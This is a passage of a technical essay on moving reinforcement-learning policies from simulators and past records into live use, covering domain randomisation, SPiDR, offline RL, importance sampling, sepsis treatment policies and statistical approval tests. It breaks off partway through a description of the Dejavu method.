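Suppose the discount company compares ten policies in a simulator. Each would earn 100 dollars per customer in practice, but the simulator's estimates are off by a random amount, typically 10 dollars in either direction. On average, the best-looking policy will appear to earn about 115 dollars. With 1,000 policies, it will appear to earn about 132 dollars but still earn 100, so the gap between the chosen policy's simulated and real earnings grows as the company compares more policies.

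Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They consider a policy that trains on n versions of a simulator, each with randomly drawn constants. Let Ĵ(θ) be the average return of policy θ in those n versions, and J(θ) its average over all possible versions. Then, on average over the random draws,

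E[ max Ĵ(θ) ] ≥ max J(θ)

Whichever versions of the simulator are drawn, the best simulated score is at least as high as the truly best policy's simulated score. That policy's simulated score is correct on average, so the best simulated score is, on average, at least as high as that policy's true score. Using more versions reduces this upward bias, because a policy is less likely to suit the peculiarities of a hundred simulators than of three.

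Muratore and colleagues assume that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulated versions, so errors are as likely to overestimate a policy's performance as to underestimate it. If every version leaves out the same thing, the error could be in either direction. A simulator with too much friction might make a policy look worse than it is. But selecting policies by their simulated performance still favours those whose performance the simulator overestimates, as happened with the overheated motors. A policy that alternates between full power and none is fast, and nothing in the simulator penalised it.

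### Training on many simulators

Domain randomisation means training a policy across many varied simulators instead of one. The drone team randomly changed the constants in their equations at the start of each practice flight, by up to 40 or 50% for most networks. The network had no exact values for drag or motor strength, so it had to learn a way of flying that worked across the whole range. During the fastest lap of the competition, the measured forces sometimes differed by more than 30% from the simulator's standard values, and the drone still finished.

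Wide variation in training limits a policy, because one that must be able to fly a sluggish drone cannot use the full performance of a responsive one. Bahnam and colleagues treated the amount of variation as a trade-off between robustness and speed, and their fastest network trained with less variation in several constants.

Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the best average return over the simulated versions, and a policy that crashes in 5% of them can still have the best average. If the real drone resembles one of those versions, it may crash on every flight. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, point out that domain randomisation gives no explicit safety guarantee and that very wide variation can make training unstable. The main alternative trains the policy for the worst plausible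 version, which tends to make it too cautious to be much use.

Han and Feng also prove that one fixed policy cannot suit every environment. The discount company's software might receive the same inputs from two markets, even though a discount earns 2 dollars more than no discount in the first and 2 dollars less in the second. A policy that sends the discount with probability p loses 2(1 − p) dollars per customer in the first market and 2p dollars in the second. At least one of these losses is a dollar or more, whatever p is. More practice won't help, because the policy's inputs don't show which market it is in. Han and Feng's solution is a policy that uses its first live results to identify its environment and takes fewer risks until then.

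### SPiDR's penalty for disagreement

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety margin to domain randomisation. Its policies must keep expected harm, which is measured separately from the reward, below a set limit. Ordinary domain randomisation only requires a policy to stay below that limit on average across the simulators, and the live system may be worse than average.

SPiDR makes the policy count extra harm wherever the simulators disagree. At each step of practice, the program gives the same state and action to several simulators with different constants and compares their predictions of the next state. If a robot takes a short step on level ground, all of them predict nearly the same position. If it leans into a fast turn, some predict that it stays up and others that it falls. The program then uses

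penalised harm = simulated harm + λ × disagreement

where disagreement is the variance of the predictions, added up over all the numbers that describe the state, and λ sets how cautious the policy must be.

The reasoning behind the penalty is an upper limit on the harm a policy can do on the live system:

expected live harm ≤ expected simulated harm + [γL / (1 − γ)] × average mismatch

Mismatch is the distance between the next state the simulator predicts and the one the live system reaches. L measures how sharply expected future harm changes when the state changes slightly, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the bracketed term equals 99 × L, so a small error at each step can allow a lot of extra harm over a whole run.

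As and colleagues prove that if the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term for the worst simulator, any policy that meets the cost limit in penalised simulation also meets it on the live system. Some policy must also be able to meet the limit. The condition on the penalty is harder to satisfy, because calculating either L or the mismatch requires data from the live system. SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute, which is reasonable if the live system is close to the simulated versions. But if all the simulators leave out the same effect, they will agree despite being wrong, and the penalty will be close to zero.

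As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, with five trials on the car and ten on the robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the limit on average harm in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it in simulation and on the machines. A rival method for robust training kept the four-legged robot on its feet in only 12% of trials, whereas SPiDR's policy never fell. SPiDR was also the only method to stay within the limit in a simulated race-car test that included effects missing from the training simulator, so its extra caution can help even when the training simulator is incomplete. However, the trials were few and the machines small, and a limit on average harm does not rule out a single disaster.

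An engineer who can run some live trials can use the simulator to learn more from them. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) adapts an older statistical technique to do this. Suppose the discount company tries a new offer on 50 real customers and earns $6 from each. In the simulator, those same 50 customers bring in $5.50 each, while the whole customer base averages $5. These 50 customers apparently bring in 50 cents more than average, so the company lowers its estimate from $6 to $5.50. Any simulator error that affects both simulated figures equally cancels out. The method still requires live trials, but it did as well as or better than the alternatives in the paper's tests.

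### The Darmstadt heating network

A factory heating system in Germany shows how a careful simulation can fail to predict live results. The ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt has a gas boiler, a heat storage tank, and two units that burn gas to produce both heat and electricity. Engineers there trained an RL policy to run this equipment, and *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes the result.

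Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three settings for each of the four machines, which gives 81 combinations. Its inputs were the tank temperatures, the heat demand, the energy prices and which machines were running, with no forecasts. The reward combined gas, electricity and maintenance costs with penalties for missing the target temperature and for switching machines on too often. The target was 70°C when the factory was producing and 55°C otherwise. If the temperature in a second tank, the buffer, left its permitted range, the existing rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range.

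The simulator was a detailed physical model that included the factory's own control logic. The engineers fitted it to measurements, and over a two-day check its totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. However, several of the fitted constants were at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed, which suggests that the model was missing something or that some measurements were wrong.

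| Measure | Rules, simulated (90 days) | RL, simulated (90 days) | Rules, live (3 days) | RL, live (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh, lower is better) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K, lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%, higher is better) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average running time of the heat-and-power units (hours, higher means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
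| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh, lower is better) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18%. On the real network, it cost slightly more than the rules, and the water fell much further short of its target. The system ran stably, but RL kept only a small advantage in emissions.

The cost figures are too close to show that RL was more expensive. The live test lasted three days, and the two controllers started with different amounts of stored heat, which matters a lot over such a short period. Cost under the rules alone differed by 0.5 cents between the simulated and live tests, more than the 0.3 cents that separated the two controllers live. The temperature result is harder to dismiss, because the shortfall was more than three times as large, but it too comes from a single short run. Still,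 the predicted saving of 18% did not appear in those three days.

The 5 to 6% error can't be compared directly with the 18% saving because the two figures measure different things. The check compared total energy over two days, and a simulator can get that total right while being wrong about the temperature in a tank at any given moment. Unlike the rules, the policy left one of the heat-and-power units off the whole time and kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging. If the engineers fitted the model mostly to ordinary operation, they had little evidence about what constant switching would do.

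A perfect digital twin would not have fixed all of the problems. Even in simulation, the policy never learned to produce electricity when prices were high. The paper attributes this to the lack of forecasts, the weighting of the reward and a discount factor that gave too little weight to the future.

Short live tests are common in this field. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, the published data from the Darmstadt experiments, contains almost 16 months of minute-by-minute demand and prices, so the engineers could simulate far more operation than they tried live. Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik (2026) ran RL on a live district-heating system without a detailed model. In *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control*, they note that most studies rely on simulations or short trials. One exception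 is *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), in which an RL controller and a more conventional one each ran the heat pump of an occupied house for a month. The three-month cooling trials of Luo and colleagues, who had no accurate simulator to train on, are another.

### Why the drone did better

For each of the team's networks, the racing drone's real lap times closely matched the average of 100 simulated runs. The simulator predicted crashes less well than lap times. The network had practised with its exact position supplied, but on the real drone its position had to be estimated from a camera and motion sensors. In sharp turns, vibration and acceleration pushed a sensor past its limit, which made the position estimate wrong. Two of the seven flights of the network that won the main event ended in crashes for this reason. In a race with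 three other drones, it flew into one of them because it had no means of detecting or avoiding other drones.

Even in this successful case, the simulator predicted performance much better than it predicted failure. This matters when a simulator is used to estimate how often a policy will do harm, because harm often comes from rare combinations of events, which a simulator is most likely to leave out.

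The drone's policy still transferred far better than the heating policy, partly because a drone's flight is easier to model. A few equations describe it, and the team could estimate most of the constants from recordings of fast flights. The heating network combines slow temperature changes with sudden switching, and it includes control logic that manufacturers often don't disclose. The drone's network also practised on what were in effect thousands of different drones, while the Darmstadt paper describes one fitted model with varied starting temperatures and mentions no variation in the model's physical constants.

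The consequences of live failure were probably just as important. Two laps took the drone around 20 seconds, so the team could see within a minute whether a change had worked. Their most reliable network made 43 flights, totalling less than half an hour, and 88% succeeded. When a drone crashed, they repaired it, flew a lap with a safer network and used the recording to readjust the camera settings. They found the overheating and the sensor fault because they could risk failures on the real drone. The heating engineers got one comparison out of three days, and in a working factory a bad result would have meant cold water on the production line.

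Engineers improve a simulator by watching a policy fail outside it, which limits how far simulation can substitute for live trials. The systems that are easiest to simulate well are therefore often those where a live failure does little damage. Where failures do serious damage, engineers need a good simulator more but have fewer ways to find its errors.

### Why organisations are harder to simulate than machines

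Suppose the discount company builds a digital twin of its customers from five years of sales records. Practising on the twin, the policy learns that offers on the last Friday of the month bring in many orders. Within a few months of live use, customers notice the pattern and start holding back their orders until that Friday. The twin could not reproduce this behaviour because the company had never offered regular discounts before, so the sales records contained no examples of it. This problem does not arise with a drone, because the air around it does not adapt to patterns in its behaviour.

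Robotics has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent people as simple figures that follow set paths and react in basic ways, which a policy may exploit. A delivery robot could learn to drive straight at pedestrians because simulated pedestrians always step aside.

Much of how an organisation works is also unwritten. The purchasing system may let any manager approve an order below 5,000 dollars, while everyone in the office knows to ask the finance director before ordering from a supplier the company is in dispute with. Copies of business software can reproduce the forms and permissions exactly, but not colleagues' objections. A simulator that contains only the official rules would therefore reward a policy for ordering without asking.

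Records are incomplete even for machines. The Darmstadt engineers could not determine exactly how much heat their storage tank held, because the temperature varied with height and the tank had only three sensors. A company's records are even less complete. They show that a customer left in June, but may omit the phone call in May when a salesperson almost persuaded the customer to stay.

Domain randomisation offers limited help with these problems. Engineers can vary a known factor such as air resistance by 40%, but they can't vary an unwritten rule they have never heard of. SPiDR's penalty also misses such a rule, because the order will produce the same acceptable result in a hundred simulated offices that all lack it.

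The safety researcher David Woods calls a general form of this problem "Doyle's catch", after the control engineer John Doyle, who described it with David Alderson in 2010. Modern simulation tools make it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything under ideal enough conditions. Real conditions are seldom ideal, so a system needs to be much more robust for actual use than for a demonstration. A digital twin of a company with tidy records and cooperative customers can produce an impressive demonstration. Tests that certify a policy have the same weakness if they run in the simulator used to train it.

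Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that the world is too big for any simulator. He and his former student Khurram Javed call this the big world hypothesis. In a 2023 seminar that Amii (2023) describes, Javed said that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy even in principle and must rely on approximations. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that the world contains many other minds, each about as complex as the agent's own, and that no program can generate accurate data about what those people are thinking. He calls any simulation of the world "microscopic" by comparison. He concludes that an agent should never stop learning, so that its approximations suit whichever part of the world it is in.

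The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving car companies have trained largely in simulation and done well. Javed asked how many engineers that had taken. He assumed the companies went through several rounds of building a simulator, finding an unacceptable gap and fixing it, and he doubted that every problem worth solving could have such a team. Sutton added that something unexpected would still happen when the car actually drove.

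The world is too large to simulate completely, but engineers don't need a complete simulator. The drone team won with a simulator that used 17 numbers and about 30 constants, because very little else affects a drone in an empty hall. Sutton and Javed's argument is stronger for organisations, where what the simulator leaves out, such as other people's plans and expectations, often determines the outcome. They also have a stake in the argument, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from experience.

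Javed still thinks that agents should practise in simulators, but ones they build themselves from experience and correct whenever a prediction turns out wrong. Engineers would no longer have to build and correct the simulator, but the agent would still need to make mistakes in the live system to find out where its simulator was wrong. In a hospital or a bank, some of those mistakes would be the ones that people use simulation to avoid.

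## Learning from past records instead of new trials

A simulator is unnecessary if the live system has already produced enough experience to learn from. Hospitals have records of many thousands of patients, which show each patient's condition, the treatment a doctor chose and what happened next. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from a fixed set of records like these, without new trials. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) suggest that engineers rely on simulators partly because offline methods don't work well enough.

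The records come from a baseline policy, which is whatever made the decisions at the time, such as a doctor, a salesperson or older software. The aim is to find a candidate policy that does better. Training can't hurt anyone, because every action in the records has already happened. The records also describe real patients or customers, so training doesn't rely on a simulator that might misrepresent them. However, if the system wrongly estimates an action's effect, it can't try the action to correct the error.

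### Why rarely recorded actions look too good

Many RL methods learn a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). This is the return the system expects if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, adjusts these values until they satisfy, on average:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′. Suppose the discount company withheld a discount from a loyal customer one week and earned $40. The value of withholding the discount is then $40 plus γ times the value of the best choice the following week.

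The company withheld the discount the following week too, so the records don't show what a discount would have earned, and a neural network has to estimate it from other customers. Taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high, just as choosing the best-looking of ten equally good policies in the simulator overstated earnings by about 15 dollars. Here the error can occur at every step, and the formula passes it back to the step before. If each maximum adds 15 dollars and γ is 0.9, the errors build up until the values are 135 dollars too high.

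A system that learns live also tends to overrate some actions, but it soon tries them, gets disappointing rewards and lowers its estimates. An offline system never gets those rewards. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the resulting policies as exploiting value that does not exist. It adds that the usual remedies from live learning, including much more data, only slightly reduce the problem.

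In their 2020 experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recorded policies that performed about 75% as well as fully trained ones and used the records to train new policies. A standard algorithm that had mastered all four simulated tasks through practice failed to learn any of them from the records. Another algorithm, which copies recorded actions that turned out better than expected, reached a decent level on two of them. The number of records made little difference.

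In medicine, the sickest patients often have the fewest comparable records. *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (2022) reports that neural networks overrate rarely recorded treatments for patients with high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure from 0 to 24. The estimates are therefore least reliable for these patients, who may also be more likely to die from a wrong dose.

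### Pessimism as a correction

Offline methods usually correct for this by discouraging actions that are rare in the records. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several ways to do this. A method can keep the candidate close to the baseline policy, or learn values that are deliberately too low. It can also train several models of the live system and penalise actions for which their predictions differ, much as SPiDR does with simulators.

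Conservative Q-learning lowers the values. During training, the program tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

prediction error + α × (average value of the actions that look best − average value of the recorded actions)

The prediction error measures how far the values are from satisfying the Q-learning formula. The part in brackets grows when an unrecorded action has a higher estimated value than the recorded ones, so the program lowers that action's value unless the data support a higher one. α sets the strength of this pessimism. At zero, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at a very high setting it does little more than imitate the baseline.

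As in live learning, pessimism can miss real improvements, and its results can be uneven. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on records of simulated patients and then ran them on the simulator. With conservative Q-learning, policies for individual patients produced the least organ failure, but policies for groups of similar patients did worse than one policy for everybody. The other two offline methods did not show this pattern. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies caution earlier, by using actions with less uncertain values when it updates its estimates.

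### Reweighting the records

Once the company has a candidate policy, it needs to know how well the candidate would perform. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records collected under another policy. The simplest method, importance sampling, weights each record by how much more or less often the candidate would have made the same choice than the policy that made it.

Suppose the old software gave discounts at random to 20% of customers, and the candidate would give them to 60%. The company has records of 1,000 customers:

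| | Discount | No discount |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the records | 200 | 800 |
| Average profit | $8 | $5 |
| Probability under the old policy | 20% | 80% |
| Probability under the candidate | 60% | 40% |
| Weight (candidate ÷ old) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Customers after weighting | 600 | 400 |

The old policy earned an average of $5.60 per customer. The estimate for the candidate is (600 × $8 + 400 × $5) ÷ 1,000, or $6.80, and the company didn't have to send a single new discount to get it. In general:

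estimated value = average of [π_new(a | s) ÷ π_old(a | s)] × reward

π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the candidate policy and the policy that produced the records take the recorded action in the recorded state. An action appears in the records with probability π_old, and the weight divides by π_old, so the action counts as often as the candidate would take it.

When a customer's history includes several decisions, its weight is the product of the weights at each step. Ten discounts in a row have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, while ten refusals have a weight of about 0.001. The candidate policy would give ten straight discounts to one customer in 165, but the old policy did so for only about one in 10 million. A set of 10,000 histories will almost certainly contain no customer with ten straight discounts. If it contains one, that customer's weight will be about six times the expected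 total for all 10,000.

A common rule of thumb for estimating how much information remains is to divide the number of records by the average squared weight. That average is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2 for one decision and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten, so the 10,000 histories provide about as much information as ten histories from customers the candidate had served. After 20 decisions, the company would need about a million histories to match one of those. This is why Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that off-policy evaluation gets harder as the two policies diverge.

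Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This adds some bias but makes the estimate steadier and keeps it within the range of outcomes in the records. But it can't restore the lost information, so if three histories have nearly all the weight, the estimate is still roughly the average of those three customers' outcomes.

The main alternative is to learn a model of customers from the records and test the candidate on it, but this has the same problems as a simulator. Doubly robust methods make the main estimate with such a model, then use importance weights to correct its errors.

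The discount company knows its old policy's probabilities exactly because its software chose at random. Doctors do not choose at random or write down how likely they were to choose another dose, so researchers have to estimate the probabilities. If a recorded treatment had a 10% chance of being chosen and researchers estimate 20%, its weight is half what it should be. Ten such errors in a row multiply, making the combined weight about a thousand times too small.

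### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat the resulting drop in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They have to adjust both as the patient's condition changes, and they disagree widely about the best doses. The problem suits reinforcement learning, but it would be unethical to let a program learn by giving patients random doses.

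The best-known attempt is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues. They trained a policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American hospital and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 others. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, the policy chose one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels. It earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. As a safeguard, they excluded changes between states that appeared fewer than five times after a given treatment.

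Weighted importance sampling estimated a median value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment decisions and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations.

The estimate of 84.5 is suspiciously high. Even if later rewards counted in full, it would imply that at least 92% of patients survive, compared with 84% in the test records. Later rewards were discounted (γ = 0.99), so a survivor with a full 18-step record scored only 84.3. If most records ran the full length, the estimate therefore implies almost no deaths. Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Better doses of existing drugs might save lives, but the high score more likely comes from a few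 heavily weighted survivors than from a policy that more than halves mortality.

Few records closely matched the policy. Patients received roughly the suggested amount of fluid only about 36% of the time. If matches were independent, about one 18-step record in 100 million would match throughout. They are not independent, so the true share is higher, but complete matches must still have been rare. If the policy always took its suggested action, any record in which the doctor departed from it even once would get zero weight. To avoid this, the researchers evaluated a softened version that followed the suggestion 99% of the time. This kept every record in the calculation but left many with almost no weight.

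They also chose their final policy from 500 candidates by its estimated score, which favours candidates whose scores are overestimated. Testing the policy on other hospitals' records helps guard against this bias, but not against errors that both sets of records share. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that, without a standard procedure, medical RL researchers have often used methods that risk overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

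### When doctors know more than the records

Both sets of records can easily share an error called hidden confounding, which arises when something missing from the records affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, the records all look identical, but any doctor at the bedside can see that 100 of the patients are much sicker. A drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in the sicker patients and from 10% to 8% in the rest. Doctors give it to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others. About 34 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated ones. An RL system trained on these records would learn to withhold the drug, even though it lowers the risk of death in both groups.

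A million more records of the same kind would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer. The bias can also run the other way, and the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. The low death rate among patients who received the suggested doses has a similar weakness as evidence. Doctors may depart from usual doses mainly when a patient is unusually ill, and such patients would die more often whatever the dose.

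*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) notes that late charting, documentation mistakes and administrative coding can make the recorded treatment differ from what the patient received. An evaluation that ignores these differences can be misleading. The paper is motivated by sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, the database Komorowski and colleagues used to train their policy.

Jeter et al. (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the study soon after it appeared and complained that medical machine learning had faced little oversight. After several reviews of the work, the AI Clinician's creators published a more detailed account, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The disagreement between scores and doctors' judgement has continued with later systems. Park, Sivaraman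 and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, observe that learned sepsis policies appear to reduce deaths when evaluated on records, but studies with clinicians suggest that many of their recommendations are spurious. They suspect that the records contain too little variety in treatments and outcomes.

### A narrower question: when to start vasopressin

The largest recent study used patient records to learn a much simpler decision. Doctors usually give patients in septic shock norepinephrine first and may add a second drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that decides only whether to start vasopressin, once each hour. They trained it on records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on records of 628 other patients from those hospitals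 and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

In the outside records, doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of patients, and the policy would have started it in 87%, usually earlier and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting the drug above a certain level of lactate in the blood, were associated with higher odds of death than usual care, so this comparison does not favor every fixed rule.

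This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the AI Clinician because the policy makes a simpler choice and the researchers checked their result in more ways, but some of those checks weaken it. When they added information about the hospital and intensive-care unit in the largest outside dataset, the odds ratio moved to 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01, which just includes 1, or no effect. With γ at 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. The result was also not significant when the policy decided every two hours instead of every hour, or when the reward gave each of its components equal weight. A real benefit could disappear in some of these tests by chance, but a doctor has no obvious reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour steps.

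Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the policy also recommended it, but only 338 (14%) of these patients started it in the hour the policy recommended. The researchers calculated that, to explain the whole association, a hidden factor would need to be linked to both agreement with the policy and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46. The model did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size.

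The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, reports that earlier randomised trials found no significant reduction in deaths with vasopressin. This is another reason for caution, because randomised trials assign treatments by chance and so avoid hidden confounding. However, those trials did not test this policy's timing, and Kalimouttou and colleagues point to a possible benefit among less severely ill patients in one trial. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians.

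Work from 2026 is still mostly retrospective. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied offline RL to steroids, another disputed sepsis treatment, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. Their policy makes one dosing decision a day, and they trained it on one American database and checked it on another. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses a language model to choose from a fixed set of treatments. The system balances imitation of past doctors against estimated benefit when choosing, and writes its explanation afterwards so that the explanation cannot influence the treatment. Both methods may improve how systems learn from records, but they do not replace trials on new patients.

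### From the records to the bedside

As of December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have tested a learned dosing policy for sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective.

The AI Clinician has come closest to use in patient care. In its first prospective study, the system ran in shadow mode, making recommendations that nobody carried out. According to MedPath, doctors on duty did not see the recommendations, and researchers showed batches of cases to off-duty doctors to check whether the advice was safe. Veeva's listing for the second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a plan to run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. The study's registry entry gives a target of 64 participants,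 a planned finish in June 2023 and a status of unknown. It lists the study as observational, so the study would not have compared outcomes between randomly assigned groups. No results appear to have been published.

Letting doctors reject a policy's advice limits the risk only if they notice when the advice is bad. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 study that put doctors in a realistic mock-up of an intensive-care unit, treats whether doctors notice bad advice as an open question. It cites an earlier experiment in which AI advice significantly changed doctors' final decisions about sepsis treatment in written cases.

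HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team behind the vasopressin study plans to put its model into clinical use. A separate trial at the Cleveland Clinic, which was recruiting in March 2026, will randomly assign 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes the trial's main aim as testing whether software in the hospital's record system can create two groups that start the drug at different times. The trial could add evidence that earlier treatment helps, but it doesn't test a learned policy.

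### Actions nobody took

Importance sampling fails completely when the baseline never took an action that the candidate would take. The weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no records to apply it to. If the discount company never sends loyal customers a discount, ten more years of records won't show how they respond to one. A pessimistic method will avoid the action, and any other method has to rely on assumptions about its effect.

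Records often cover the narrowest range of actions where failure does serious harm, because careful people don't try dangerous actions to see what happens. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that violations of safety limits will probably be very rare in the records of a live system, so a policy may have few examples of what it must avoid. An advertising company can show random adverts to 1% of visitors at little cost and record the exact probability of showing each one, whereas a hospital can vary treatment at random only within a trial, and only where doctors don't know which option is better.

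Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe offline learning as the first round of a longer process. Engineers train a policy on the baseline's records, run it on the live system, and use the new records to train the next one. The owner usually sets a minimum level of performance before the first policy can go live. Off-policy evaluation can help show whether the policy meets that standard where it resembles past practice, but the first evidence about its other decisions comes from the first patients or customers it treats differently. Offline learning therefore moves the risk of a failed trial from training to the first live use.

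## Deciding whether a trained policy may go live

Someone has to decide whether a candidate policy may replace the baseline before the policy has made any live decisions, whether it comes from a simulator or from past records. Approving a bad policy does much more harm than refusing a good one. If the discount company refuses a good policy, it misses some profit and can test again later, but if it approves a bad one, it loses customers and money until someone notices.

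Suppose a good candidate would add $10,000 over a year and a bad one would lose $200,000. Approving a candidate makes money on average only if the chance that it is bad is below about 4.8% (10,000 ÷ 210,000). If the gain and the loss were equal, the threshold would be 50%. One can build this caution into a statistical test by assuming that the candidate is bad and approving it only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption.

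### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) made such a test part of the learning method. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as the baseline's average return, and an error rate, such as 5%. The program then returns either a policy or "No Solution Found". If its assumptions hold, the probability that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most the chosen error rate.

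The program uses a fifth of the baseline's records to choose one candidate and keeps the rest to test it. It tests only one because each extra candidate would be another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. If the program tested two bad candidates on the same records, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%.

The test uses importance sampling to estimate the candidate's return from the baseline's records, then calculates a lower limit on the true value. A few huge weights can make that limit useless. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), a companion paper by the same researchers, used 100,000 simulated runs of a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. Returns lay between 0 and 1, and the reweighted average was 0.191. The largest reweighted return was 316, but in principle one could have reached about 2.5 billion. Because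 of that possibility, a standard formula gave a 95% confidence lower limit of −5.8 million. Capping the reweighted returns at around 100 raised the limit to 0.154. Capping is safe here because it can only cause the test to underestimate the candidate's return.

The strict version of the full method needed 900 recorded runs to improve the car's policy. A version that estimates uncertainty by resampling the records needed as few as 50, but its rate of wrong approvals can exceed the permitted 5% for some kinds of data. In the experiments, wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% for the car, and there were none in a small grid world or in an advertising task built from a large company's data.

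*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) offers a compromise between approving and refusing a whole policy. Where the evidence is too weak to choose an action, the program abstains and uses the baseline's action. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

Even if a test approves at most 5% of bad policies, a large share of the policies it approves can be bad when most candidates are bad. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are bad, and the test passes 5% of them and half of the 100 good ones. It approves 45 bad policies and 50 good ones, so about 47% of the approved policies are bad. A team that produces mostly bad candidates therefore needs a stricter test than a team that produces mostly good ones.

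### How Dejavu tests a candidate from a simulator

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, apply a similar test to policies trained in simulation. Their method, Dejavu, limits harm instead of guaranteeing a minimum return. It needs a baseline that already runs safely on the live system, and it works as follows:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline, with a penalty for moving too far from it.
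2. Freeze the candidate, so that nothing about it changes during the test.
3. Let the baseline keep running the live system, and reweight its records to estimate how much harm the candidate would have done.
4. After each batch of records, calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected harm.
5. Promote the candidate as soon as the bound is at or below the cost limit. Refuse it if the budget for records runs out or if it has little prospect of passing.

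The reweighting in step 3 goes through each recorded run one decision at a time:

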